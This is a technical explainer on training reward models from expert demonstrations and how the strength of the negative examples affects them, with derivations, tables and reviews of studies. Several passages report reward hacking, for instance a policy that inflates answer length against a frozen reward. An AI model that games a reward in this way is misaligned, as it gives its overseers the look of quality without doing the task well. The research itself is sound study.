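# How strong the negative examples should be when a reward is trained from demonstrations

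## How a reward is learned from demonstrations, and what makes a negative easy or hard

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these scores to pick the highest-scoring of several generated answers, or to train the language model further so that its answers score higher. They usually train the reward model on human preferences, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which one they like more. These labels cost money to collect and are often noisy.

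A demonstration is an expert's response to a prompt, used as the positive example for that prompt. The expert may be a human specialist or a stronger model. Demonstrations often exist already, but they come without the bad answers that a reward model needs for comparison. Commonly, a language model answers the same prompts, and the reward model is trained to score those answers below the demonstrations. These answers are called negatives, and the model or other source that produces them is called the generator. It is not obvious how strong the generator should be, because a weak one produces negatives that are easy to spot, while a very strong one produces negatives that may be no worse than the demonstrations.

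Two models are always available to serve as the generator, which produces the negative examples. The base model has not yet seen the demonstrations, though it is often already a capable chat assistant. The fine-tuned model is the base model after supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each demonstration word by word until the model imitates the expert. The policy is the language model that developers train or steer with the reward, and it may or may not be the generator.

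Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, placed this approach within inverse reinforcement learning, an older field that infers a reward from observed behavior. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes reward training as learning to distinguish expert demonstrations from the model's own responses.

Training works on pairs. Take a demonstration and a negative for the same prompt, and call the score of the first minus the score of the second the margin. The pairwise loss, or Bradley–Terry loss, is

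loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is close to zero when the demonstration scores far above the negative, 0.69 when the two scores tie, and larger when the negative scores higher. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss. Its algorithm alternates between training the policy against the current reward and retraining the reward on demonstrations paired with fresh answers from that policy.

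### What the loss recovers

Suppose that the expert gives response y to prompt x with probability p_expert(y|x), that the generator gives it with probability p_generator(y|x), and that the two write independently of each other. Now fix any two responses, A and B. In some training pairs A is the demonstration and B the negative, and these turn up in proportion to p_expert(A|x) · p_generator(B|x). In others the roles are reversed, in proportion to p_expert(B|x) · p_generator(A|x). On these pairs the loss amounts to an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, in which σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)) is the predicted chance that A is the demonstration. A loss of this kind is lowest when the predicted chance equals the true frequency. Setting the two equal, and taking the log-odds of both sides, gives

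r(x,A) − r(x,B) = log[p_expert(A|x)/p_generator(A|x)] − log[p_expert(B|x)/p_generator(B|x)].

Since this must hold for every A and B, the reward that minimises the loss is

r(x,y) = log[p_expert(y|x)/p_generator(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result. The term c(x) does no harm. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

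The formula gives a response a high reward when the expert is much more likely than the generator to write it, whether or not the response is good. If experts make fewer mistakes than the generator, accuracy raises the reward, and if they open with a certain phrase more often, that phrase raises it too. Anything the two sources have in common cancels out, however important it is. If the generator writes as grammatically as the expert, for example, the reward gives no credit for grammar.

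The same loss can be used with human preference labels, which record a person's comparison of two answers rather than only where each answer came from, as labels from demonstrations do. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) analyzes the case in which annotators pick each response with a probability proportional to its appeal. The best reward is then the logarithm of the annotator's own preference distribution, again up to a constant.

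Some methods train a classifier instead of a pairwise reward. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) start from a classifier D that estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration. Given equal numbers of demonstrations and generated responses, the best possible D is p_expert/(p_expert + p_generator), and its log-odds are the same log ratio as above. They state that a reward model of this kind learns to tell where responses came from, and they warn that it can pick up differences between kinds of writer instead of differences in quality.

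The derivation assumes that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the log ratio, that data are plentiful, and that the positive and the negative are independent given the prompt. These conditions hold only roughly in practice. Pukdee and colleagues caution that independence fails when, for instance, somebody makes the positive by editing the negative. Minimizing the loss then gives the closest approximation possible with a single score per response. The generator's outputs must also overlap with the demonstrations. If the generator would never write anything resembling them, the ratio is infinite, and training can keep widening the margin without reaching a minimum.

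In one case, a developer should want a reward for everything that separates the expert from the generator. Reinforcement learning for language models normally maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy is then proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. If r is the log ratio of the expert's probability to the generator's, β is 1 and the reference model is the generator, the generator's probabilities cancel and the best policy is the expert, including both its accuracy and its mannerisms. The guarantee covers only that combination, so it does not hold when the reward is used to train some other policy or to rank a handful of answers from one model.

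### Two senses of difficulty

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which weights each pair by σ(−margin). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and about 0.018 at 4, so a pair that the reward already separates by 4 has roughly one twenty-eighth the weight of a tied pair. If the negative scores higher, the weight is above 0.5 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Easy pairs therefore have little effect on training once the reward separates them clearly, by whatever means.

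A positive and a negative can be easy to tell apart because their sources are easy to identify. Length, layout and favorite phrases are source cues, meaning they reveal which generator wrote a response but not how good it is. A pair can also be easy because the quality gap is wide, with the positives much better than the negatives by some outside measure. Weak generators tend to make pairs easy in both respects, which is why people confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. Two models of equal ability may have quite different habits, and a model can copy an expert's layout perfectly while getting the arithmetic wrong.

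It is easy to tell which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which several models answered the same prompts and a simple classifier predicted which one wrote each answer. The classifier was very accurate across many combinations of models. For chat-trained models, even the first few words helped identify the source. A reward model trained on demonstrations from one model and negatives from another could therefore reach a low loss by recognizing the source of an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

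*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap in capability between two generators from the gap in quality between the two answers in a single pair, and notes that the second gap can vary enormously across pairs from the same generators. A weak model sometimes gets the answer right. If its answer is at least as good as the demonstration, it is a false negative, and training on it pushes the reward in the wrong direction. As the generator approaches the expert in capability, near-expert negatives (those close to the demonstration in quality) and false negatives both become common.

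Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) show how far apart the two senses can be in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They trained two classifiers, one for answers to adults and one for answers to children, to separate demonstrations by the model GPT-5.1 from answers by the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used eight named features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. On held-out data, a random demonstration scored above a random model answer with probability 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They then tried best-of-N selection, sampling 16 responses from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The chosen answer beat another random candidate in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. For adults it won 54.1%, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

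Their explanation is that separating demonstrations from the model's answers is a different task from ranking those answers against each other. When every candidate comes from the same model, the cues about its source are much the same, so the reward has to rely on whatever else it learned. The candidates were also rather alike, so choosing among them could not help much, which probably explains part of the disappointing figure.

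Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, are more hopeful about source cues. They concede that a judge may begin with length, formatting and word choice, but in their method the generator trains against the judge and comes to match the demonstrations on these cues, so the cues stop being informative. The judge must then find deeper differences or fail to tell the generator's outputs from the demonstrations. Their results fit this account, though the clearest successes came on tasks such as multiplication, where the answer is a number and has hardly any style to begin with.

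### A worked example

Suppose that responses differ in only two features, independent of one another: whether they carry a certain style marker, say a bold heading, and whether they are correct. The marker appears in 95% of the demonstrations, and 90% of the demonstrations are correct. Because the features are independent, the log ratio splits into a sum with one term for each. If a share p of demonstrations and a share q of negatives have a feature, then having it rather than lacking it is worth

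log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]

units of reward. Take first a weak generator, which uses the marker 5% of the time and is right 60% of the time. The marker is worth 2.94 + 2.94, or about 5.9. Correctness is worth 2.20 − 0.41, or about 1.8. A wrong answer in the right style therefore beats a correct answer in the wrong style by about 4.1 units, and it does so under the reward that fits the data perfectly. More demonstrations would not help.

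The table compares this with two stronger generators. Its last column gives 4[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)², the number of responses needed from each source for the difference in correctness to be two standard errors from zero.

| Generator | Has marker | Correct | Worth of marker | Worth of correctness | Responses per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 60% | 5.9 | 1.8 | about 15 |
| Fine-tuned | 90% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.81 | about 100 |
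| Near-expert | 95% | 88% | 0 | 0.2 | about 2,000 |

With the fine-tuned generator, the order is right, but the correct answer without the marker leads by only 0.06, which a small estimation error could reverse. The near-expert generator removes the style problem because it uses the marker exactly as often as the expert does. The remaining preference for correctness is faint, and detecting it takes about 130 times as much data as it did with the weak generator. Even these estimates of how much data is needed are optimistic, because they assume that somebody has checked each response, whereas a reward model is given only the text and has to learn what correctness looks like.

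The gradient weight makes this problem worse for the weak generator. In about 90% of its pairs, the demonstration has the marker and the negative lacks it. Once the reward has learned to favor the marker, such a pair has a margin of about 5.9 if the two answers are equally correct, so its gradient weight is about 0.003. Most of what training can still learn about correctness must then come from the roughly one in ten pairs whose responses match in style. This matters only when data or training time is limited, as it is in practice.

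The weak generator's reward can still be useful. It gives correctness more weight than either of the other two rewards does, and it causes harm only where style and correctness conflict. If a developer used it for best-of-N on the fine-tuned model, about 72% of the model's answers would be correct and have the marker, so nearly any handful of samples would contain such an answer, and it would score highest. But real responses carry many source cues at once. If the cues are independent, their effects on the reward add up, and few candidates will have them all. A correct answer that lacks several cues can then score below a wrong one that has them all.

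Pukdee and colleagues ran a synthetic test relevant to the same trade-off. They fixed a true reward over 16 items and drew negatives that ranged from almost always low-scoring to almost always high-scoring. Both extremes gave low values of what they call connectivity, a measure of how well the compared pairs determine the scores of all the responses, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. The test supports using negatives of intermediate strength, but with a large reservation, because they adjusted the positives along with the negatives to keep the target reward the same. When a developer changes the generator and keeps the demonstrations, the target changes, as the three rows of the table show, and so does the amount of data needed to reach it.

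### Why DPO experiments are indirect evidence

Much of the experimental work on strong and weak responses never trains a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that any policy defines a reward of its own:

implicit reward = β · log[policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)].

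DPO uses this quantity as the score in the pairwise loss and trains the policy directly. An explicit reward model instead has an extra output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into a score. Both have the same loss and the same weight of σ(−margin), and the log-ratio derivation applies to both whenever the label records only the source. DPO experiments on pairs of model outputs are therefore relevant to rewards learned from demonstrations. For example, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) always treats the larger model's answer as the better one and derives how well a single style feature then predicts the label.

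These experiments are still indirect evidence. Their positives come from an ordinary model, which may not be an expert or even better than the model being trained. The outcome is usually the policy's benchmark score, which depends on the optimisation as well as the reward. Most importantly, the two kinds of reward generalise differently even when trained on the same data.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same preference pairs, starting from the same six language models. On new examples from UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset they trained on, the explicit rewards ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, the implicit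 rewards did better, ranking 72.0% of pairs correctly compared with 62.1% for the explicit ones.

They attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on individual words. When training raises the score of one response, an explicit reward also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to be similar in meaning. With an implicit reward, the effect also depends on whether the same words occur, and the score of a close paraphrase can even fall. In a small controlled test, they trained rewards to prefer a few fixed sentences of agreement over a few of disagreement, then reworded all the sentences. The explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

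Wiliński and colleagues tested DPO on pairs with demonstrations as positives and the policy's saved answers as negatives. Starting from the base model, the DPO policy won 46.9% of decided comparisons against that model, so it had not improved. A policy trained with their explicit reward won 72.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, the two were much closer, at 82.0% for DPO and 85.8% for the explicit reward. These results don't isolate the effect of making the reward explicit, because their explicit reward used only the eight chosen features, two of which were quality ratings from another model, and they kept refitting it as the policy changed. Still, the results suggest that DPO failing on a set of negatives is weak evidence that an explicit reward would fail on them too. Where the failure comes from surface wording, the results of Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO will tend to exaggerate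 it.

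## Base-model and fine-tuned-model negatives compared on GPT-4 demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar made the most direct early comparison of base-model and fine-tuned-model negatives, in a paper first posted in May 2024 and revised in January 2025. They trained explicit reward models, so their results are direct evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations. The models were small even for 2024, and the work is now dated. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, though two from 2026 are relevant to the reasoning behind it.

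For each prompt, responses could come from GPT-4 (the expert), the base model, or the fine-tuned model. Three reward models were trained on responses from these sources, and a fourth was trained on human preferences for reference. In the names of the first three, the source of the negatives comes first, with "Init" standing for the initial (base) model and "SFT" for the fine-tuned model.

| Reward model | Negatives | Positives |
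|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Base model | GPT-4 demonstrations |
| SFT-Demo | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4 demonstrations |
| Init-SFT | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
| Human-Pairwise | Answers people rejected | Answers people preferred |

Unlike the others, Init-SFT uses none of GPT-4's text in its training pairs. It replaces the demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's imitations, and the reward model learns to score these above the answers the same model gave before fine-tuning.

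### The heterogeneity argument

Sun and van der Schaar expected Init-SFT to do best and thought SFT-Demo the most likely to go wrong, because of what they call heterogeneity. GPT-4 and the model being trained have different habits of wording and format, so the reward may depend mainly on signs of which model wrote a response. Fine-tuning brings the small model closer to GPT-4 in quality, but differences in habit remain. When the fine-tuned model supplies the negatives, the quality gap is smaller, so those signs can have more influence on the reward. Init-SFT compares the same network before and after some extra training, so its positives and negatives should share most of their habits.

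The log-ratio formula makes the argument more exact. For any response,

log(p_GPT-4/p_base) = log(p_GPT-4/p_fine-tuned) + log(p_fine-tuned/p_base).

With unlimited data, the Init-Demo reward is the sum of the Init-SFT reward, which favors what the model learned in fine-tuning, and the SFT-Demo reward, which favors what it failed to learn.

Suppose again that GPT-4 is right 90% of the time, the fine-tuned model 80% and the base model 60%. Suppose also that a style cue appears in 95% of GPT-4's answers and 5% of the base model's. The fine-tuned model may use the cue in only 5% of its answers if it hasn't learned it, or in 90% if it has. The table shows how much reward each feature is worth.

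| Reward model | Cue that fine-tuning misses | Cue that fine-tuning copies | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | 5.89 | 5.89 | 1.79 |
| SFT-Demo | 5.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Init-SFT | 0 | 5.14 | 0.98 |

The argument holds only for cues that fine-tuning fails to copy. SFT-Demo gives such a cue about seven times the weight of correctness, Init-Demo gives it about three times, and Init-SFT gives it no weight. When fine-tuning does copy the cue, SFT-Demo is the least affected of the three and Init-SFT is badly affected.

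These are also the cues that matter most in best-of-N selection from the fine-tuned model. Nearly all of its answers contain a copied cue, so that cue seldom affects which candidate is selected. A missed cue appears in only 5% of answers, but at least one of 50 candidates will have it 92% of the time. Init-Demo and SFT-Demo would both score that answer higher than a correct one without the cue.

### The experiment

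GPT-4 produced the demonstrations by completing conversations from HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic released with human preference labels. On the Harmless part, GPT-4's content filter reduced 42,500 training prompts to 25,600 demonstrations. The Helpful part yielded 42,700 demonstrations from 43,800 prompts. The model trained on Harmless was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the model trained on Helpful was Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters.

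Sun and van der Schaar trained each reward model once, with the same settings, and then left it fixed. They did not refresh the negatives as the policy improved, because such training takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of N answers from the fine-tuned model to each held-out prompt. They then used a separate, publicly available reward model to compare the chosen answer with the one the fine-tuned model gives without random sampling. They capped answers at 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) on Harmless and 128 on Helpful, the average lengths of the demonstrations.

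The table shows how often the chosen answer won on Harmless, and the last column gives the average score from the outside reward model. The fine-tuned model scored 1.785 on the same scale without any selection.

| Reward model | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 | Score at N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | 0.401 | 0.396 | 0.311 | 0.231 | 0.193 | 1.330 |
| SFT-Demo | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.284 | 0.225 | 0.167 | 1.306 |
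| Init-SFT | 0.594 | 0.721 | 0.752 | 0.818 | 0.805 | 2.333 |
| Human-Pairwise | 0.565 | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 2.058 |

Init-SFT did better than the reward trained on human preferences. Selecting answers with Init-Demo or SFT-Demo made them worse, and the selected answers got worse as the number of candidates grew. For Helpful, Sun and van der Schaar plot the results without tabulating them, and they report that Init-SFT had the highest win rates and matched or surpassed the preference-trained reward.

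### How much the negatives mattered

Only the comparison of Init-Demo with SFT-Demo isolates the effect of the negatives, since both use GPT-4's answers as positives. Base-model negatives did better at every N, by 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points, but the reported error ranges overlap each time. The results for the five values of N probably come from the same reward models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be.

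Init-Demo and Init-SFT use the same base-model negatives but different positives, and the change in positives raised the win rate at N = 50 from 0.193 to 0.805. In this experiment, the choice of positives mattered far more than the choice of negatives, which had little or no effect. Init-SFT's weak negatives do not explain its success, because Init-Demo had the same negatives and failed.

Init-Demo and SFT-Demo both ranked answers roughly backwards, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about which negatives would suit a reward that works.

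### Why the rewards ranked backwards

The heterogeneity argument does not fully explain this failure. Selecting answers by a cue unrelated to quality would do about as well as selecting at random, for any N. The results instead got steadily worse, so the features that the reward scored highly must have correlated with low scores from the outside reward model.

One likely reason is that the demonstrations did not get higher scores from the scoring model than the fine-tuned model's answers did. On Harmless, GPT-4's answers averaged 1.704 and the fine-tuned model's averaged 1.785. Sun and van der Schaar note that GPT-4 refused to answer some of the harmful test prompts. The negatives for SFT-Demo were therefore slightly better than the positives by this measure, and a reward model that ignored style and learned only this kind of quality would still have ranked answers backwards. Many of the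 pairs must have contained false negatives. Init-Demo avoids this problem if GPT-4's answers are better than the base model's, but its ideal reward has two parts, one of which is the SFT-Demo reward, and the win rates suggest that the SFT-Demo part dominated.

The reversed gap is only 0.08, though, much smaller than the damage. If selection with SFT-Demo had only made the answers more like GPT-4's, their average score should have been near 1.704 rather than 1.306. Best-of-N picks extreme answers instead of typical ones, so it could overshoot. The reward may also have favored GPT-4's mannerisms, and GPT-2 may have produced poor answers when it happened to imitate them. The length cap may have added another cue. If it applied to the negatives but not to the demonstrations, many demonstrations were longer than any negative, and the reward would have favored answers that continued until the cap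 cut them off.

Helpful is the fairer test of the argument because the fine-tuned model still fell short of GPT-4 there, so the demonstrations were better than the negatives on average. But the detailed figures are for Harmless.

The same kinds of pairs did much less harm when Sun and van der Schaar used them to train a policy directly, though this evidence is indirect. On both tasks, DPO on demonstrations paired with base-model answers gave a better policy than DPO on human preferences. With fine-tuned-model negatives, one round of self-play fine-tuning, a relative of DPO, lowered the Harmless score only from 1.785 to 1.753. These methods keep the policy fairly close to its starting point, whereas best-of-50 selects the answers that the reward rates highest, where its errors are likely to be worst.

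### Why Init-SFT worked

The success of Init-SFT is easier to explain. Both of its sources are models that the developer holds, so nobody needs to train a reward model to estimate the log ratio: the two models can supply the probabilities of any answer, and the reward is

r(x,y) = log p_fine-tuned(y|x) − log p_base(y|x).

Sun and van der Schaar tried the exact calculation on Harmless and got a win rate of 0.835 at N = 50, compared with 0.805 for the trained Init-SFT model, so the trained model evidently came close to its theoretical target. They still prefer the trained model in most settings, because the exact calculation requires keeping two or three language models in memory.

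The formula gives a high reward to answers that fine-tuning made more probable. Choosing among the fine-tuned model's answers with it pushes the model further in the direction in which fine-tuning had already moved it. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the fine-tuned model, the best policy is proportional to

p_fine-tuned(y|x) · [p_fine-tuned(y|x)/p_base(y|x)]^(1/β).

Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolation, and it explains how the chosen answers could score 2.333 when the demonstrations scored 1.704. It works well if fine-tuning mostly improved the model but had not gone far enough. If fine-tuning also introduced a bad behavior, the reward strengthens that too.

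Replacing the demonstrations also has a drawback. The Init-SFT pairs contain no examples of what GPT-4 does that the fine-tuned model failed to learn, so the reward cannot favor it. This probably mattered little for harmless replies of 48 tokens, but it could matter a great deal when the expert is better at something a small model cannot imitate, such as a long chain of correct reasoning.

### GPT-4's judgments

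Sun and van der Schaar also asked GPT-4 to compare answers under heavier selection. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. The table gives the shares of wins, ties and losses for the source named first.

| Comparison | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT selection against the fine-tuned model | 0.677 / 0.147 / 0.176 | 0.932 / 0.039 / 0.029 |
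| Human-Pairwise selection against the fine-tuned model | 0.486 / 0.260 / 0.254 | 0.943 / 0.036 / 0.021 |
| Init-SFT selection against Human-Pairwise selection | 0.422 / 0.351 / 0.227 | 0.318 / 0.298 / 0.383 |

Init-SFT clearly improved on the fine-tuned model. It beat the preference-trained reward on Harmless and lost to it slightly on Helpful, so the claim that it can do without preference labels is reasonably well supported in this setting. But GPT-4 did not judge Init-Demo or SFT-Demo, so its judgments can't help in choosing between base-model and fine-tuned-model negatives.

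The judges may not be fully reliable. GPT-4 was a judge and had also written the demonstrations, so it may favor answers that resemble its own. On Harmless, it compared answers only on harmlessness, so a safe but useless reply could win. The outside reward models were built on GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B, which belong to the same families as the models they scored. No people rated the answers. Each task also had its own base model, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from that of the model.

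### Later tests of the same worry

Wiliński and colleagues ran the nearest later experiment. They describe the Init-SFT recipe but did not rerun the comparison. In one set of runs, they fitted their eight-feature reward with GPT-5.1's demonstrations as positives, then held it fixed while training a policy on it by reinforcement learning. The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chat model.

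With base-model negatives, a random demonstration initially outscored a random negative with probability 0.831. With fine-tuned-model negatives, the probability was 0.522, hardly better than chance, so fine-tuning had removed nearly all of the difference that these features could detect. The policy trained against base-model negatives won 67.0% of decided comparisons with the base model, while the one trained against fine-tuned-model negatives won 58.1%, far below the 79.0% that the fine-tuned model won before any reinforcement learning.

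Answer length caused most of the difference between the two policies. The reward fitted to fine-tuned-model negatives gave longer answers higher scores, and during training the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a demonstration outscored one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the two policies performed about equally, at 83.2% with base-model negatives and 83.7% with fine-tuned-model negatives.

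These results support the idea that a stronger negative leaves the reward more vulnerable to a stray cue. They do not isolate the effect of the negative, because each reward trained the same model that had supplied its negatives, so the policy changed too. They also suggest keeping the expert's answers and removing the cue from what the reward model sees, which differs from Sun and van der Schaar's remedy.

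In a smaller check, Wiliński and colleagues measured how much their classifiers' ability to separate sources depended on the answers coming from two different models. With both audiences pooled, the classifiers ranked a GPT-5.1 demonstration above an answer from GPT-OSS-20B with probability 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one with the instructions used for demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the probability fell to 0.676. Some of that drop may reflect answer quality rather than authorship, since GPT-5.1 is also the stronger model.

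A reward trained on human experts' demonstrations can also learn their style without their accuracy. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell programmers' bug fixes from those of a seven-billion-parameter model, then rewarded the model for fixes that looked human. The model learned to make small edits, as the programmers had, but its fixes became no more accurate. When only fixes that passed a set of tests could earn that reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the size of an edit being easy to see in a demonstration, while its correctness is only implicit. The negatives always came from the model being trained, so the experiment does not compare negatives from different models.

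## Negatives from a model that improves between rounds

Sun and van der Schaar trained each reward once, on a fixed set of negatives. But training a policy with a reward should produce a better model, which can then write the next set of negatives. Repeating the cycle produces a series of rewards trained on the same demonstrations and increasingly strong negatives. Zeng and colleagues did this for summaries and dialogue. Their main aim was a better policy, but they also tested the reward after each round. Their reward models are explicit, so these tests are direct evidence about the rewards.

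### What a later round can teach

In each round, the ideal reward is the log ratio of the expert's probability to that of the policy that wrote the negatives, so anything the policy has learned since the last round counts for less. Suppose that 98% of demonstrations answer the question the user asked and 80% reason carefully. The starting policy answers the question 90% of the time and reasons carefully 50% of the time, and after one round these rates rise to 97% and 60%. In the first round, answering the question raises the reward by 1.7 and careful reasoning raises it by 1.4. In the second, the increases are 0.4 and 1.0, so careful reasoning, the finer distinction, now counts for more than answering the question.

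If the policy ever matched the expert, the reward that minimizes the pairwise loss would give every answer the same score. Training a policy on that flat reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original fine-tuned model, would give back the original model. The derivation by Zeng and colleagues avoids this problem. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable, and they improve it by raising the scores of demonstrations and lowering those of the policy's answers by equal amounts. Once the policy matches the expert, these changes cancel and the reward stays the same. In their experiments, however, they minimize the pairwise loss, which would keep flattening the reward. The reward from the last round may therefore not be the best one for scoring answers in general.

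### Summaries

The first experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to be summarized. Other researchers had already trained the expert, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, on human preferences. The expert wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on these summaries to produce the first policy, then improved it in each round by reinforcement learning.

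They tested each reward on held-out pairs of summaries that people had compared. The reward's accuracy rose over successive rounds, though they show this only in a plot. The policy improved too. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the expert's 24% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 33% by the end.

These results suggest that a reward can keep improving as its negatives improve, at least while the expert is well ahead. At a win rate of 33%, the policy was still clearly worse than the expert, so the experiment did not test near-expert negatives. The result is also less surprising because the expert had learned from human preferences about summaries, so its demonstrations already carried information about what the test measured.

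### Dialogue

For dialogue, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a large set of conversations written by ChatGPT. The policy and the reward model both started from a Mistral model with seven billion parameters that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The first round's negatives therefore came from a fine-tuned model, and negatives of this kind led Sun and van der Schaar's reward to rank answers backwards.

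Zeng and colleagues tested the rewards on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each reward scored the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Category | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| Chat Hard | 50.1 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety | 62.2 | 50.2 | 48.9 |
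| Reasoning | 74.1 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Average | 55.9 | 68.5 | 69.8 |

For comparison, the implicit reward from self-play fine-tuning averaged only 38.9 after two rounds.

Most of the improvement came in round 1, from training on demonstrations at all. Only the change from round 1 to round 2 can show the effect of stronger negatives. Between those rounds, the policy's score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33, so the negatives did get stronger. Average reward accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. It rose by 4.2 points on Chat Hard and 6.2 on Reasoning but fell by 3.8 on Chat.

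This pattern fits the log-ratio formula. Most Chat pairs contain a good answer and a much weaker one, whereas Chat Hard pairs differ in details, such as whether an answer that reads well also follows the instruction. Once the policy has learned the basics, its negatives no longer train the reward on them, so the reward should shift toward finer points. This explanation is conjecture, and the changes are small. The loss on Chat is about 14 of 358 pairs, and the gain on Chat Hard is about 19 of 456. The gain on Reasoning is larger, but its mathematics pairs contain a correct answer by a person and a wrong one by a model, so the reward could have ranked some of them correctly from signs of who wrote each answer.

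Safety fell by 13.2 points, but 12.0 points of that drop came in round 1, before the negatives had improved, so stronger negatives are not the main cause. A likelier cause, though this is also a conjecture, is that UltraChat contains few harmful requests. The reward would then learn that expert answers are detailed, and it would score a detailed answer to a dangerous request above a short refusal. If so, a better generator would not help much, because the demonstrations rarely show the expert refusing. The category also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the better answer is to comply. A score near 50 could mean that the reward got most of these right and most of the refusals wrong.

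### Stronger negatives or more training?

A later round also adds more training. Zeng and colleagues describe updating the reward model in each round of the dialogue experiment. If round 2 continued from the round 1 reward, it was a second pass over the demonstrations, which might have helped even with the old negatives. This objection applies less to the summary experiment, where they describe starting the reward model from the fine-tuned model. They don't report training a dialogue reward for a second pass on the original negatives, which would have shown whether the extra training alone helped.

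The new negatives also differ from the old ones in more than quality. To train the dialogue policy, Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt, used the round 1 reward to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on the pair. The policy therefore learned to write answers that the round 1 reward scored highly, including ones it overrated. Using those answers as negatives in round 2 corrects the overrating. Answers from an equally good but unrelated model might not have had the same effect.

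An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), offers a partial check. They derived the same contrast between demonstrations and the current policy's answers, but trained their explicit reward for only one round to save computation. They also tested a version that needs less computation and, like DPO, trains the policy directly. In that version, they varied how often the policy generated new negatives. The table gives the average benchmark score of a seven-billion-parameter model that started at 59.48.

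| Passes over the data | New negatives once every two passes | Five times every two passes | Eight times every two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60.32 | 60.71 | 59.85 |
| Four | 61.02 | 61.03 | 60.25 |

With the amount of training held fixed, fresher negatives helped by at most 0.4 points, and the schedule that refreshed them most often did worse than the one that refreshed them least often. Going from two passes to four helped in every column. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the policy's benchmark scores, not the accuracy of a reward, but it suggests that stronger negatives may not account for all of the round 2 gains.

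### What happens when the reward stays frozen

Updating the negatives helps more clearly when a policy trains against the reward for a long time. The best comparisons come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat's answers as demonstrations and trained explicit rewards with the pairwise loss. In the frozen version, they fine-tuned the policy, trained a reward on its answers for two epochs, and then froze the reward while the policy trained against it. In the updated version, the reward kept training on the policy's current answers.

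With the frozen reward, the policy began reward hacking after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for GPT-5-Chat's answers on the main test set. With the updated reward, Ye and colleagues saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. Answers still became somewhat longer, averaging 414 tokens for the seven-billion-parameter policy, up from 345 before training. They also required acceptable answer length when choosing which saved version of a policy to evaluate.

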